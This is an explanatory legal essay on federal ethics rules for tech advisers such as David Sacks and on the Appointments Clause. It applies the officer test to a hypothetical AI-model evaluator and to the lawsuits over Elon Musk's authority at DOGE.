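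Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specialises in government ethics, told NPR (2025) that the arrangement was "like a presidential pardon in advance". The practical effect is similar, since prosecutors cannot charge someone under section 208 for work that a valid waiver permits. Unlike a pardon, though, a waiver is legally available only if the official granting it makes the finding that Congress required. Clark's criticism is strongest if the White House made that finding without good grounds, but this is hard for outsiders to judge without knowing the value of his holdings.

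Sacks denied having a conflict and pointed out that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Hoffman told The New York Times that government service had cost him money and that OGE had determined which types of AI investment he should sell and which he could keep. A commentary in Fortune expressed doubt that a man with $2 billion had gone to Washington to enrich himself. It accepted that he and his friends would naturally benefit if he did the job well, but considered this a minor drawback of having someone in the White House who understood AI.

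This is the best argument for the waiver, and it resembles the one Donald Nelson made for dollar-a-year men in 1942. Its weakness is that Sacks could have sold more of his portfolio without losing his knowledge of technology, although shares in private start-ups are hard to sell quickly.

The dispute over how many days Sacks worked also affects the case for the waiver, because the White House had justified it partly by saying that SGEs serve "on a temporary basis", as Senator Warren's office noted. The 130th business day of the administration fell on 25 July 2025, but the White House counted only the days Sacks worked as its adviser and did not publish the number.

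After leaving the White House post, Sacks expected to make recommendations on a broader range of technology as co-chair of PCAST, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down, moves to*. As an SGE, he would still need a waiver or an exemption for matters that affected his investments. He would now be eligible for the committee waiver, which would let the White House weigh its need for him against the conflict, however large his holdings were.

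In October 2026 Trump gave the White House post to a full-time official, naming Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI czar, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. The Senate had confirmed Clayton to his intelligence post earlier that year. Nominees for such posts must file public financial disclosures, so outsiders can learn far more about his investments than they could about Sacks's.

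### Other appointees with AI investments

Full-time officials can have large AI investments too. In 2026 ProPublica searched the financial disclosures of Trump's political appointees and found that 380 appointees or their spouses held Nvidia stock or had other financial ties to the company. More than 320 had ties to Alphabet and more than 240 to Meta.

These figures measure how common such investments are, not how many appointees have broken the law. Someone with shares in all three companies appears in all three counts. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, so many ordinary investors own some of it, and OGE's exemption would cover an appointee with $10,000 of its stock. Still, the counts suggest that an administration trying to remove everyone with an interest in AI from AI policy would have to recuse many people.

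ProPublica connects the investments of Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, with his official work. Burgum leads the administration's effort to build AI infrastructure, and his department has offered public land for data centres. According to an analysis by the campaign group Save Our Parks, he has between $18.1 million and $64.4 million invested in AI companies through an investment firm he co-founded. He met representatives of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet more than 20 times between January and November 2025.

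Several ethics specialists told ProPublica that Burgum's investments appeared acceptable under criminal law. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group CREW argued that non-criminal rules also require officials to avoid the appearance of a conflict, and that these rules cover his support for data centres on federal land. Richard Painter, the former Bush White House ethics lawyer, would have insisted that he stay out of such decisions. Burgum's department replied that he had met all his ethics obligations and that his investments did not drive his decisions.

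Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal court data, showed two for fiscal year 2026 on its page *Sec. 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. The number is probably low both because most officials follow advice to recuse themselves and because conflicts are hard to detect and prove. A waiver also prevents prosecution.

### Loyalty, future jobs and broad policy

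The engineer could comply fully with section 208 and still favour her lab. If she resigned, gave up her shares and had no agreement to return, the lab would normally no longer count as a recent employer under the impartiality rule after a year, and she could recommend approval of its next model. Her closest friends might still work there, and she might sincerely believe that its approach to safety was the best. Her judgment could then be just as partial as a shareholder's. But officials are entitled to have opinions, and a law against professional loyalties would exclude nearly everyone with experience of building advanced models.

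Broad policy is the most valuable area in which section 208 lets officials act despite a financial interest. If a national strategy raised the value of every AI company by 10 per cent, the engineer would gain $300,000 on her $3 million in shares, as much as she would gain if her lab's model were approved. She must stay out of the approval decision, but she could help write the strategy if it was general enough. Congress had good reason to limit the ban, because every official has some financial interest in tax rates or economic growth. The limit works less well when a few companies would receive much of the benefit of a policy that formally applies to everyone.

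The law also mostly doesn't cover hopes of a future job. Section 208 applies once an official begins to negotiate with a prospective employer, and the standards of conduct apply a little earlier, such as when the official sends a résumé. Neither covers an official who has contacted nobody but expects a favourable decision to help them get a job at a lab later. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that AI companies use such hiring to obtain weaker regulation and lucrative contracts. The Revolving Door Project, which published her article, campaigns against corporate influence in government. A list of hires cannot establish that anyone changed a decision to get a job.

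In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann tested whether examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office favored firms that might later hire them. Many examiners later join the law firms that file patent applications. These examiners had granted applications from their future employers at a rate between a tenth and a fifth higher than those from other firms. They showed much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The resulting patents also attracted fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker applications and had not simply gone to work for the firms with the best ones.

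Other research suggests the opposite. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, across 284 civil cases. Their results mostly fitted the idea that lawyers who want a good private job pursue cases harder to show their skill, although some lawyers appeared to go easier on potential employers.

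The difference may arise because a trial lawyer can impress a future employer by winning, whereas a patent examiner who refuses an application mainly disappoints the firm that filed it. An official who approves AI models would be closer to the examiner's position, because the likely employers would be only a handful of labs, all of them frequent applicants.

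## When a government worker must be appointed as an officer

Suppose the lab engineer resigned, sold her shares and gave up her right to return, so that conflict-of-interest law no longer kept her from approving AI models. Her approvals could still be invalid under the Constitution's Appointments Clause if the wrong person had appointed her.

### The purpose of the clause

By default, the President must appoint every officer with the Senate's consent. Congress can make exceptions only for inferior officers, for example by letting a department head appoint them.

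The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (updated May 2026) describes two main purposes of the clause. One is to stop Congress from filling executive posts with its own choices, while giving the Senate a check on the President's choices. The other is to keep the number of people with appointing power small, so that the public knows whom to blame for a bad appointment. The head of a bureau inside a department generally does not count as a department head, so if the engineer's post were an office, the director of her testing unit could not appoint her alone.

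The clause does not deal with an appointee's outside loyalties. A department head could lawfully appoint the engineer as an officer while she still held $3 million in lab shares, and only ethics law would then limit her conduct. The clause also does not cover ordinary federal employees, who make up most of the workforce. People outside government are subject to separate limits on delegating public power to private parties.

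Under the current test, a government worker is an officer only if they both hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), combining two older lines of cases that each addressed one of the conditions.

### Temporary work and continuing positions

In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court considered a surgeon who examined people claiming or receiving government pensions. He worked only when the Commissioner of Pensions sent him a case. He did not have to keep an office open to the public, and he received a fee for each examination. The Court held that he was not an officer because his duties were "occasional and intermittent".

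In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), importers disputed the customs value of their goods. The customs collector had selected a merchant with special knowledge of the goods to help reappraise them, and the importers argued that this merchant was an officer who had not been properly appointed. The Court held that he was not an officer because he had no general duties and his role ended with the case. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably call in the engineer to judge one unusual model without making her an officer, even if her finding was binding.

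An end date does not settle the matter, however. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court thought it clear that an independent counsel was an officer, although her post would end when she finished one investigation. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) drew three factors from early cases for judging temporary posts:

- whether the duties would continue if someone else took over;
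- how long the post is likely to last;
- whether its duties are more than incidental to the regular work of government.

A federal appeals court applied these factors in 2022 and found that certain court-appointed special prosecutors held continuing positions. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) added that a new temporary post is more likely to be continuing if officers have traditionally done the same work and the work would continue in a single post with little interruption. Otherwise Congress could avoid the clause by letting an important post expire each year and then recreating it.

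These factors concern the post, so the 130-day limit on each special government employee (SGE) does not determine whether the post is continuing. If an agency filled a standing post of chief model evaluator with a series of SGEs who each worked 120 days, the post would still be continuing.

An unpaid person can be an officer too, although the Supreme Court treats a salary set by statute as evidence of an office. The Office of Legal Counsel noted in 2007 that most federal officers in the 1790s had no salary and lived on fees from the people they served.

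### What counts as significant authority

The modern test of authority comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created the Federal Election Commission, and members of Congress had chosen some of its commissioners. The Court allowed the commission to investigate elections and to collect and publish information about them, since a congressional committee could do the same. But it held that only properly appointed officers could make rules, issue advisory opinions, decide who was eligible for public funds or sue people to enforce the law.

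The Court has never defined significant authority precisely. In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), it held that special trial judges of the US Tax Court were officers. These judges had considerable discretion in taking testimony, running trials, ruling on evidence and enforcing orders to disclose documents. In *Lucia*, the Court held that the administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission had nearly the same powers and were also officers.

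In *Lucia*, the Court held that a person can be an officer without the power to make a final decision, rejecting the view of some lower courts. The judges in that case issued initial decisions, which the commission could review. If it chose not to, the judge's decision became the commission's own.

Neither case is a close match for the engineer, who would not run trials. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2007 opinion is closer, because it lists granting government licences among the sovereign powers an office can carry. Approving or refusing AI models would be a licensing power with large effects on private companies. The opinion also lists legal authority over contracts and over the receipt and spending of public money.

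A worker can have a share of such power without being an officer. For example, the Office of Legal Counsel's 2025 opinion classes federal agents who arrest people and government lawyers who conduct cases as employees, because the law gives those powers to their superiors and the superiors limit their discretion. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have proposed a much broader test, under which any civil official with an ongoing statutory duty would be an officer. The office rejected it, partly because large parts of the federal workforce might then need a constitutional appointment.

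According to the Congressional Research Service, the courts have not settled whether awarding contracts and grants is significant authority. It may be, because deciding who is eligible for funds was one of the powers at issue in *Buckley*, and a contract binds the government. But states and private organisations routinely decide how to distribute federal money under grant programmes, and many of the people who make those decisions hold no federal appointment.

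The 2007 opinion treats military posts as offices because they carry the power to command. The technology executives in the Army's Detachment 201 are therefore probably officers already, even though the Army describes their role as advisory. Being military officers would not let them run a civilian licensing office. In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court allowed military officers to serve as military judges without a second appointment, partly because judging was closely connected to their existing duties.

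### Inferior and principal officers

How an office must be filled depends on whether its holder is a principal or an inferior officer. A principal officer always needs Senate confirmation, but an inferior officer might not. An inferior officer has a superior other than the President, and the cases mostly concern how much control that superior must have. The importance of the work does not distinguish the two, because both exercise significant authority.

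*Edmond v. United States* (1997) involved civilian judges whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed to the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court. A senior official set their rules of procedure and could take them off judicial work without giving a reason. He was not allowed to influence their decisions, but another executive-branch court could review their rulings. The Supreme Court held that this combined supervision made the judges inferior officers.

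The patent judges in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) could reconsider patents the government had already issued, and no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed them, a method valid only for inferior officers. The Court held that their unreviewable power was incompatible with that form of appointment.

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court considered the US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of medical experts who recommend services such as health screening. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, private insurers had to cover certain recommended services at no cost to patients. An employer and others argued that the Task Force's members had become principal officers, so the President had to appoint them with the Senate's consent.

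Six of the nine justices disagreed because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could dismiss the members at will and could review and block their recommendations before they took effect. The majority did not require that he review every recommendation or have the power to order the members to make a particular one.

A Harvard Law Review essay argues that the decision clarified the test but left the relationship between dismissal and review unclear. Officers are inferior if a superior can both dismiss them and review their decisions. It is less certain whether one of these powers is enough, but the Court treated the patent judges as inferior officers once their director could review their decisions, even though he could not dismiss them at will.

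An AI regulator could easily meet this standard. If a Secretary could overrule the engineer and dismiss her, she would be an inferior officer even if he had never read any of her first 100 approvals. The Court reasons that the President stays accountable because his appointee could have stepped in. That makes sense when the appointee can tell which decisions need attention. But if all the agency's technical staff had come from labs, the Secretary might have no independent way to identify an approval he should block.

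### Who may make the appointment

A law must give the President, a court or a department head the power to appoint an inferior officer, but it does not have to name the post. In *Edmond*, a statute allowing the Secretary to appoint "officers and employees" of the department was enough. In *Braidwood*, the majority found that power by reading two enactments together.

A department head with this appointment power cannot pass it to a subordinate, as the Court noted in *Braidwood*. The director of an agency within the Department of Health and Human Services originally appointed the Task Force's members. In June 2023, while the case was under way, the Secretary ratified those appointments and began choosing members himself.

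Subordinates may still find, interview and recommend candidates, as long as the department head approves the choice. A lab might suggest its own engineer. The Congressional Research Service describes the permissible role of private groups as an open question, but the American Bar Association has advised presidents on judicial nominees since 1952. The engineer's appointment as an officer would probably be valid if the Secretary approved it himself and a statute gave him the power to appoint her, but it would be defective if a personnel office hired her without his approval.

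Acting officials are a partial exception to Senate confirmation. Congress lets the President choose certain people to run a department while its top post is vacant. Courts have often upheld these appointments by citing *United States v. Eaton* (1898), in which the Supreme Court treated a vice-consul who stood in for a sick consul-general as an inferior officer. One appeals court accepted a former attorney general's chief of staff as acting attorney general. In March 2025, Justice Department lawyers went further and claimed that the President has inherent power to name acting officials where no statute prevents it. Some courts have rejected that claim.

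### Posts that no law created

The words "established by law" raise a problem when the President gives someone power without using a post that Congress created. The government argues that the clause does not apply to a person who holds no office with formal powers from Congress. Two district courts rejected this argument in preliminary rulings about Elon Musk's role at DOGE.

The argument has some support in the Supreme Court's wording. In *Lucia*, the Court wrote that a person "must occupy" a continuing position established by law to be an officer. Since the Appointments Clause applies only to officers, someone with no such position would seem to fall outside it. But everyone in *Lucia* agreed that a statute had created the judges' posts, so the Court had no reason to consider what happens when no statute has created a post.

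Lower courts disagree about how much Congress must do to establish a post. Several have accepted posts that an agency created by regulation, if a statute allowed the agency to create them. Others have looked for a description of the post in the statute itself. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that certain immigration officials who issue removal orders do not hold a continuing position established by law, because no statute set their duties, pay or method of appointment and the department could assign the work to any number of employees. An AI regulator could try to rely on the same reasoning by letting dozens of employees sign approvals as an occasional task.

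In *Tucker v. Commissioner* (2012), a taxpayer challenged the status of hearing officers in the Internal Revenue Service's appeals office. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, doubted a strict reading of the Appointments Clause. It thought it would be "anomalous" to exempt existing posts from the clause merely because nobody had formally created them, even though Congress had given them significant authority. The court did not have to decide the point, and held that the hearing officers were employees rather than officers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *Officers Under the Appointments Clause*, an article on the litigation.

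The government can also distinguish *Tucker*, because the D.C. Circuit was discussing posts to which Congress had assigned authority, and Congress may have assigned none to an informal White House role.

Justice Thomas addressed that situation more directly in a concurring opinion in *Trump v. United States* (2024). He questioned whether any law had created the office of the special counsel prosecuting Donald Trump. English kings had created and filled offices as they wished, and the Declaration of Independence had complained of a "multitude of New Offices". The framers therefore let the President fill offices but left it to Congress to create them. On this view, exercising significant power without a lawful office itself violates the Constitution. Thomas wrote only for himself, but under his reasoning the lack of a lawful office, which is the government's best fact, would count against it.

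The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, rejected a purely formal test in 2007. It gave the hypothetical example of Congress authorising a contract for someone to supervise the Justice Department. The contractor would have an attorney general's continuing powers, so Congress could not avoid the Appointments Clause by pointing out that it had created no "office" of attorney general.

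Part of the same opinion helps the government. It requires a post to have some continuing legal authority, and excludes a person who only assists an official or whose duties exist "only at the whim of its superior". In the contract example, Congress itself had granted the power. A presidential aide who gives orders without any statute or delegation authorizing them is harder to fit into the office's test.

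The Office of Legal Counsel returned to the subject in an opinion on 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office. Its summary of the test requires a continuing position that is part of the federal government and does not include "established by law" as a separate condition. In a footnote, the office referred readers to its earlier discussion of that phrase and declined to say more because the Supreme Court had not focused on it. The summary fits poorly with the government's later argument in court, but the opinion does not settle the question and cannot bind judges.

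Under the government's reading, oddly, a President who asked Congress to create a powerful post would need a valid appointment to fill it, while one who bypassed Congress would not. The government reasonably answers that a person without legal authority cannot bind anyone and that each decision belongs to the official who formally makes it. But if that official is only passing on someone else's orders, the government is assuming what the challengers dispute.

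### Applying the test to four posts

The table assumes that the engineer takes each post in turn at a civilian agency that oversees AI.

| Post | Continuing position | Significant authority | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser on model releases | Possibly | No, if her advice binds nobody | Employee |
| SGE who cancels contracts | Yes, if someone else would take over the same duties | Unsettled | Possibly an inferior officer |
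| Evaluator whose finding takes effect unless a superior overrules it | Probably | Probably | Inferior officer, if a superior can overrule and dismiss her |
| Head of a temporary office | Depends on its duties and expected life | Only if the post has real legal power | Principal officer, if she has that power and answers only to the President |

Before 2010, members of the Preventive Services Task Force were not officers, because doctors and insurers could ignore their recommendations. Congress gave some of those recommendations legal force in 2010, which turned advice into authority even though the members still only made recommendations. The engineer could likewise go from employee to officer without any change in her daily work if Congress required the agency to follow her advice.

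An engineer who has not been appointed as an officer can have a great deal of influence, as long as the official in charge is free to reject her recommendations. In *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), an official without a constitutional appointment had developed a plan for staff cuts and carried out most of it. The D.C. Circuit saw no violation if a properly appointed official had final authority over the plan. A Secretary who accepted all the engineer's recommendations would therefore probably satisfy the Appointments Clause, even if he understood few of them.

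Whether the SGE who cancels contracts must be appointed as an officer depends largely on the scale of her power. The 2007 opinion supports treating legal authority over contracts as the kind of power an officer holds, while the 2025 opinion stresses how important the authority is. Ending a small order for office equipment under fixed rules would hardly qualify. Choosing which of an agency's research contracts to end, on policy grounds, looks much more like an officer's work. If she only prepared a list and a contracting officer decided independently on each item, she would be closer to the adviser.

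She might also avoid officer status because her job is temporary. If the agency hired her for one review of one set of contracts, she could compare herself to the merchant appraiser in *Auffmordt*. That comparison would be weaker if the agency kept finding new contracts for her to review or replaced her when her days of service ran out.

The evaluator resembles the judges in *Lucia*, whose decisions could become final if their superiors took no action. A court might still treat her differently, since those judges presided over formal hearings and she mainly runs tests. But she would decide whether a company could release a product, so it seems safer to assume she is an officer. The Secretary would then have to approve her appointment. If Congress barred him from reviewing her findings, she might need Senate confirmation.

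The agency could probably avoid this by changing one rule, so that the evaluator's finding had no effect until the Secretary adopted it. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, held that a regional fishery council's power to propose fishing plans was not significant authority, because the Commerce Secretary had ultimate responsibility and could reject them. Even if the Secretary signed all of the evaluator's findings without reading them, so that the approvals were the same as under the current rule, the evaluator would no longer be an officer.

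The head of a temporary office could hold a continuing position if the office was due to last for years and a successor would inherit her duties. The three-year limit on temporary organisations under section 3161 of Title 5 is long enough to make this plausible. But because that section covers only staffing, she would become an officer only if a statute or a delegation gave her significant authority. In that case, reporting directly to the President would count against treating her as an inferior officer, because an inferior officer must have another superior.

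### What a court can do about a defective appointment

When an improperly appointed official has decided someone's case, the usual remedy is a new hearing. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court ordered one for a member of the Coast Guard because two of the three judges who had upheld his conviction had invalid appointments. The Court also ordered a new hearing in *Lucia*. It required a different judge, even if the first had since received a valid appointment, because a judge who has already decided a case can hardly approach it afresh.

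A person who objects to an official's appointment must do so in time, and what counts as in time depends on the type of proceeding. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed people claiming Social Security benefits to raise the objection in federal court even though they had not raised it before the administrative judge.

Courts can also sever a provision, which means refusing to enforce one part of a statute while leaving the rest in place. In *Arthrex*, the Court severed the provision that prevented the patent office's director from reviewing the judges' decisions. It sent the dispute to the acting director to decide whether to rehear it, rather than ordering a new hearing. If a statute barred the Secretary from overruling the engineer, a court could fix the defect the same way, and the engineer's earlier finding might survive.

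The mildest remedy leaves past acts in force. In *Buckley*, the Court accepted what the Federal Election Commission had already done and gave Congress 30 days to reconstitute it before most of its powers lapsed. Undoing all of an agency's past acts can create chaos for people who relied on them. But the Court has since limited that part of *Buckley* to its facts, and in *Ryder* it refused to use the same reasoning to deny a convicted man a new hearing.

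None of these remedies fits the SGE's cancelled contracts well. There was no hearing to repeat, and a company that lost its funding months ago may have dismissed its staff. A court could set the cancellation aside, or the proper official could try to ratify it by adopting the decision as his own afterward. An appeals court accepted such a ratification in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the defect there was the director's protection from dismissal, not her appointment. If courts also allowed ratification for invalid appointments, a department head might be able to validate a year of cancellations at once.

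One ruling can also affect many people outside the case. After *Lucia*, the Justice Department reportedly advised department heads to ratify the appointments of their administrative law judges, and many agencies did so. They also reassigned cases in which someone had already objected to the judge's appointment.

All these remedies depend on somebody bringing a challenge. A lab would have good reason to examine the engineer's appointment if she rejected its model, but none if she approved it. Rivals or members of the public might object to an approval, but they would first have to show a court that it had injured them. Judges are therefore more likely to hear about a defective appointment from a lab she treated strictly than from anyone who thought her too lenient.

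## The lawsuits over Elon Musk's authority at DOGE

On 13 February 2025, two groups sued Elon Musk, arguing that he was using an officer's power without a valid appointment. In *Does v. Musk*, people who worked for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's foreign aid agency, sued in Maryland. In *New Mexico v. Musk*, 14 states sued in Washington, where Judge Tanya Chutkan later joined their case with a similar one from four nonprofits. Neither case seems to have reached a final judgment by late 2026. District judges have let both proceed, but the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, thought in March 2025 that the government would probably win.

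| Date | Court | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | District court, Washington | Did the states face imminent, irreparable harm? | No restraining order |
| 18 March 2025 | District court, Maryland | Were the USAID workers likely to win? | Yes, so the judge issued an injunction |
| 28 March 2025 | Fourth Circuit | Was the government likely to win its appeal? | Yes, so the court put the injunction on hold |
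| 27 May 2025 | District court, Washington | Had the states made a plausible claim? | Yes |
| 13 August 2025 | District court, Maryland | Had the workers made a plausible claim? | Yes |
| 23 March 2026 | District court, Washington | Had the nonprofits made a plausible claim? | Yes, on two of their four counts |

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the rulings on plausibility did not establish what Musk did.

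### How DOGE was built

President Trump created DOGE through Executive Order 14158 on 20 January 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (2025), Chutkan's first long opinion in the case, describes its three parts:

- The US DOGE Service is the main body. It is the renamed US Digital Service, a technology unit that President Obama set up inside OMB in 2014.
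- The temporary organisation sat inside the US DOGE Service. Trump created it under section 3161 of Title 5 to advance his "18-month DOGE agenda", with an end date of 4 July 2026.
- DOGE teams work inside the agencies. Agency heads had to set them up in consultation with DOGE's administrator, who reports to the White House chief of staff.

The order gave DOGE the fairly modest task of modernising the government's software and computer systems. It also required agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and systems.

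By 26 February, Trump had expanded DOGE's role in five more orders. Agencies had to consult their DOGE teams on hiring and new regulations, and work with those teams to review contracts and grants and end some. Under one order, an agency could not fill a vacancy that its DOGE team lead wanted to leave empty, unless the agency head decided otherwise. Formally, then, agency heads kept the final decision, and DOGE could not cancel a grant or dismiss a civil servant by itself.

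The legal basis for DOGE was thin. Section 3161 covers only the temporary organisation, and Trump cited no statute for the larger US DOGE Service. Congress had funded the old Digital Service, but only to improve technology. Chutkan compared Trump's order with one that President George W. Bush signed in 2007 to create a temporary office for Iraq. Bush also cited section 3161, but he added a statute that let him assign foreign affairs work to the State Department.

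### Musk's status and his public statements

The government classified Musk as a special government employee (SGE) and a senior adviser to the President. In a court filing quoted in the ABA Journal, the Justice Department argued that he "has no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself" and could only advise Trump and pass on his instructions. The administration also maintained that Musk was not DOGE's administrator, and in late February it named Amy Gleason as acting administrator.

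Musk and Trump described his role differently in public. The states collected their statements in the complaint, and Chutkan repeated many of them in her opinion. On 1 February Musk called USAID officials and pressed them to let DOGE staff into the building. The next day he posted, "We spent the weekend feeding USAID into the woodchipper." He also announced that DOGE was rapidly shutting down payments to a Lutheran charity. The White House press secretary told reporters that Trump had given Musk the job of starting up DOGE. Trump described sending Musk to examine the Education Department and the Pentagon. When reporters asked whether any part of government was off limits to Musk, Trump replied that he and Musk hadn't discussed it much.

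The posts are imperfect evidence, because Musk had reasons to exaggerate his role and a boast about closing an agency does not show who signed the papers. Musk also recalled that he asked Trump several times whether he was sure about closing USAID, and that Trump said yes each time. The government can argue from this that the President made the decision. The challengers can answer that an adviser who only passes on instructions would hardly need to ask whether his superior was sure.

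The states also alleged, more specifically, that DOGE staff gave USAID's acting leaders a list of 58 people, nearly all senior career officials, to put on leave. They said that the acting Treasury Secretary was put on leave after he refused to stop payments, and that Labor Department leaders told employees to do whatever Musk's team asked. Trump's orders described consultation, but if these accounts are accurate, DOGE's role was often closer to giving orders.

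### The USAID workers' case

The USAID workers' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) described Musk as having a White House office, a team he directed across the government and "no supervising official". The workers all sued under pseudonyms. By March there were 26 of them, a mix of current and recently dismissed employees and contractors.

Judge Theodore Chuang ruled for the USAID workers on 18 March 2025. He found that Musk had firm control over DOGE and had probably acted as its administrator, whatever his title, according to The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Dismantling of USAID Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2025). Chuang thought Musk had used enough authority to need Senate confirmation. He ordered DOGE to restore the workers' email, payment and other systems, and barred it from dismissing USAID staff, closing buildings or ending contracts without permission from an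 official with legal authority at the agency.

Chuang also reasoned that, because Congress had created USAID, Musk and DOGE had probably deprived elected lawmakers of their power to decide "whether, when and how" to close it (Fortune, 2025). This objection to the closure doesn't depend on Musk's status, because even a properly appointed cabinet secretary could not abolish an agency that a statute requires.

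emptywheel's *Judge Rules Appointments Clause Against DOGE Likely to Succeed* (2025) points out that the ruling on Musk's appointment covered only two of DOGE's acts at USAID, the ones that the record tied to Musk himself: shutting down the agency and closing its building. The injunction also allowed DOGE to carry on with anything that USAID's own officials approved. An official who agreed with DOGE, or feared it, could therefore make most of its work lawful under the order by approving it.

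The government appealed, and on 28 March three Fourth Circuit judges put the injunction on hold. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, joined by Judge Paul Niemeyer, thought the evidence so far showed that Musk was an influential adviser, but not that he had made the decisions in place of the President or USAID's officials. He accepted that DOGE's part in the closure was unusual, but wrote that "unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional". He also acknowledged that the workers might find better evidence as the case went on.

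The third judge, Roger Gregory, agreed to the stay for a different reason. He thought the executive branch had probably violated the Constitution by dismantling USAID, but that the workers had sued the wrong people, naming Musk and DOGE but not the officials with formal power over the agency. Anyone challenging a decision of this kind faces a practical problem, because the government can answer a suit against the adviser by saying that the official decided, while a court hearing a suit against the official may never consider the adviser's role.

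Chuang and the Fourth Circuit majority both treated approval by a properly appointed official as important, but they disagreed mainly about what the evidence proved. Chuang saw no such approval for two acts, and the majority was not persuaded that Musk had been responsible even for those.

On 13 August 2025 Chuang refused to dismiss the case, except for the claims against Trump. He reasoned that orders against lower officials could give the workers an adequate remedy. According to *J. Doe 4 v. Musk*, a summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that had filed a brief supporting the workers, Chuang rejected the government's main argument, that the Appointments Clause could not apply to Musk because he held no office created by law. The decision is consistent with the Fourth Circuit's stay because the appeals court had doubted the workers' evidence, while Chuang now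 had to assume that their allegations were true.

### The states' case

On 18 February 2025, Chutkan denied the states' request for a temporary restraining order that would have kept Musk and DOGE out of several agencies' data systems and stopped them from dismissing staff there. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New Mexico v. Musk*, she wrote that the states had a credible claim "with serious implications" and that even the government conceded it could see no apparent legal source for some of the powers DOGE was using. But she found that the states had not shown with clear evidence that they themselves were about to suffer irreparable harm.

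By 27 May, when Chutkan ruled on the government's motion to dismiss, the states could cite specific losses. Washington State University had been expecting about $9.5 million from USAID. New Mexico's mining agency could not draw on federal grants for making abandoned mines safe, such as by covering deep shafts and putting out underground coal fires. New Mexico also objected that DOGE had gained access to its bank details through the Treasury and the Labor Department.

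The government replied that the agencies' decisions had caused these losses. A plaintiff normally cannot blame a defendant for someone else's independent choice. Chutkan held that this rule did not help Musk even if agency staff "technically pushed the button", because an act obtained through threats is not independent.

The government also argued that no SGE could be an officer, because the status is temporary by definition. Chutkan disagreed, because the statutory definition of an SGE expressly includes officers. She also cited the civilian judges of the US Court of Military Commission Review as a counterexample. The Defense Department has classed them as SGEs, although the President nominated them and the Senate confirmed them.

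Chutkan then applied the officer test to Musk's alleged role as leader of DOGE, rather than to his employment status. The main DOGE body had no end date, and Trump could choose another leader, so the position was not tied to Musk personally. The states alleged that Musk made decisions about spending, contracts, federal property and the survival of whole agencies, and answered only to Trump. Chutkan concluded that these allegations described a principal officer, who needs Senate confirmation.

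### Whether an official's approval was enough

The government's fallback argument was that even if Musk had given the orders, the states had not shown that the responsible officials failed to approve them. It relied on *Andrade v. Regnery*, the 1987 case in which an official without a constitutional appointment had planned staff cuts and largely carried them out.

Chutkan distinguished *Andrade* on two grounds. The judges in that case had a full factual record, which showed that a properly appointed official had adopted the cuts before they took effect. She had no such record and had to accept the states' claim that Musk and DOGE staff acted themselves. She also thought the government had applied *Andrade* to the reverse situation. Under *Andrade*, staff may develop a policy for an official to adopt, but the states alleged that Musk gave the orders and the officials carried them out, some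 because they feared losing their jobs.

The second answer is persuasive as far as it goes, but it does not settle whose decision it is when an adviser can get the official who signs it dismissed. Suppose the White House asked the lab engineer to speed up approvals of AI models and gave her no formal post. If she sent the Secretary recommendations that he was free to reject, *Andrade* would protect the approvals he signed. If he signed because she could get him dismissed, under Chutkan's reasoning the decisions would be hers. But a President can usually dismiss a department head who refuses an instruction, and can send that instruction through an aide, so the threat alone would not show who had made the choice. A court would also need to know whether the President had decided to approve those models or had left the selection to the engineer.

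The same distinction matters for Musk. Trump may well have decided to close USAID, as Musk's account suggests, but he is much less likely to have chosen each of the 199 contracts whose termination DOGE announced on 7 February 2025. If agency officials did not choose them either, someone at DOGE probably did.

### When the states left the case

The states made little use of their May victory. In June they told the court they no longer planned to seek a preliminary injunction, and in November Chutkan asked both sides whether there was still a live dispute.

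The 14 states voluntarily dismissed their claims on 15 December 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Musk Appointment/authority*. Bloomberg Government's *State Officials End Case Over Elon Musk’s US Government Role* (2025) reported the notice of dismissal the next day. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's March 2026 opinion, *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, also records the dismissal and cites the states' notice as docket entry 116. King (2026), in *Court advances lawsuit against DOGE*, wrongly describes the states as still taking part when Chutkan ruled that month, probably because the nonprofits' case continued under New Mexico's name.

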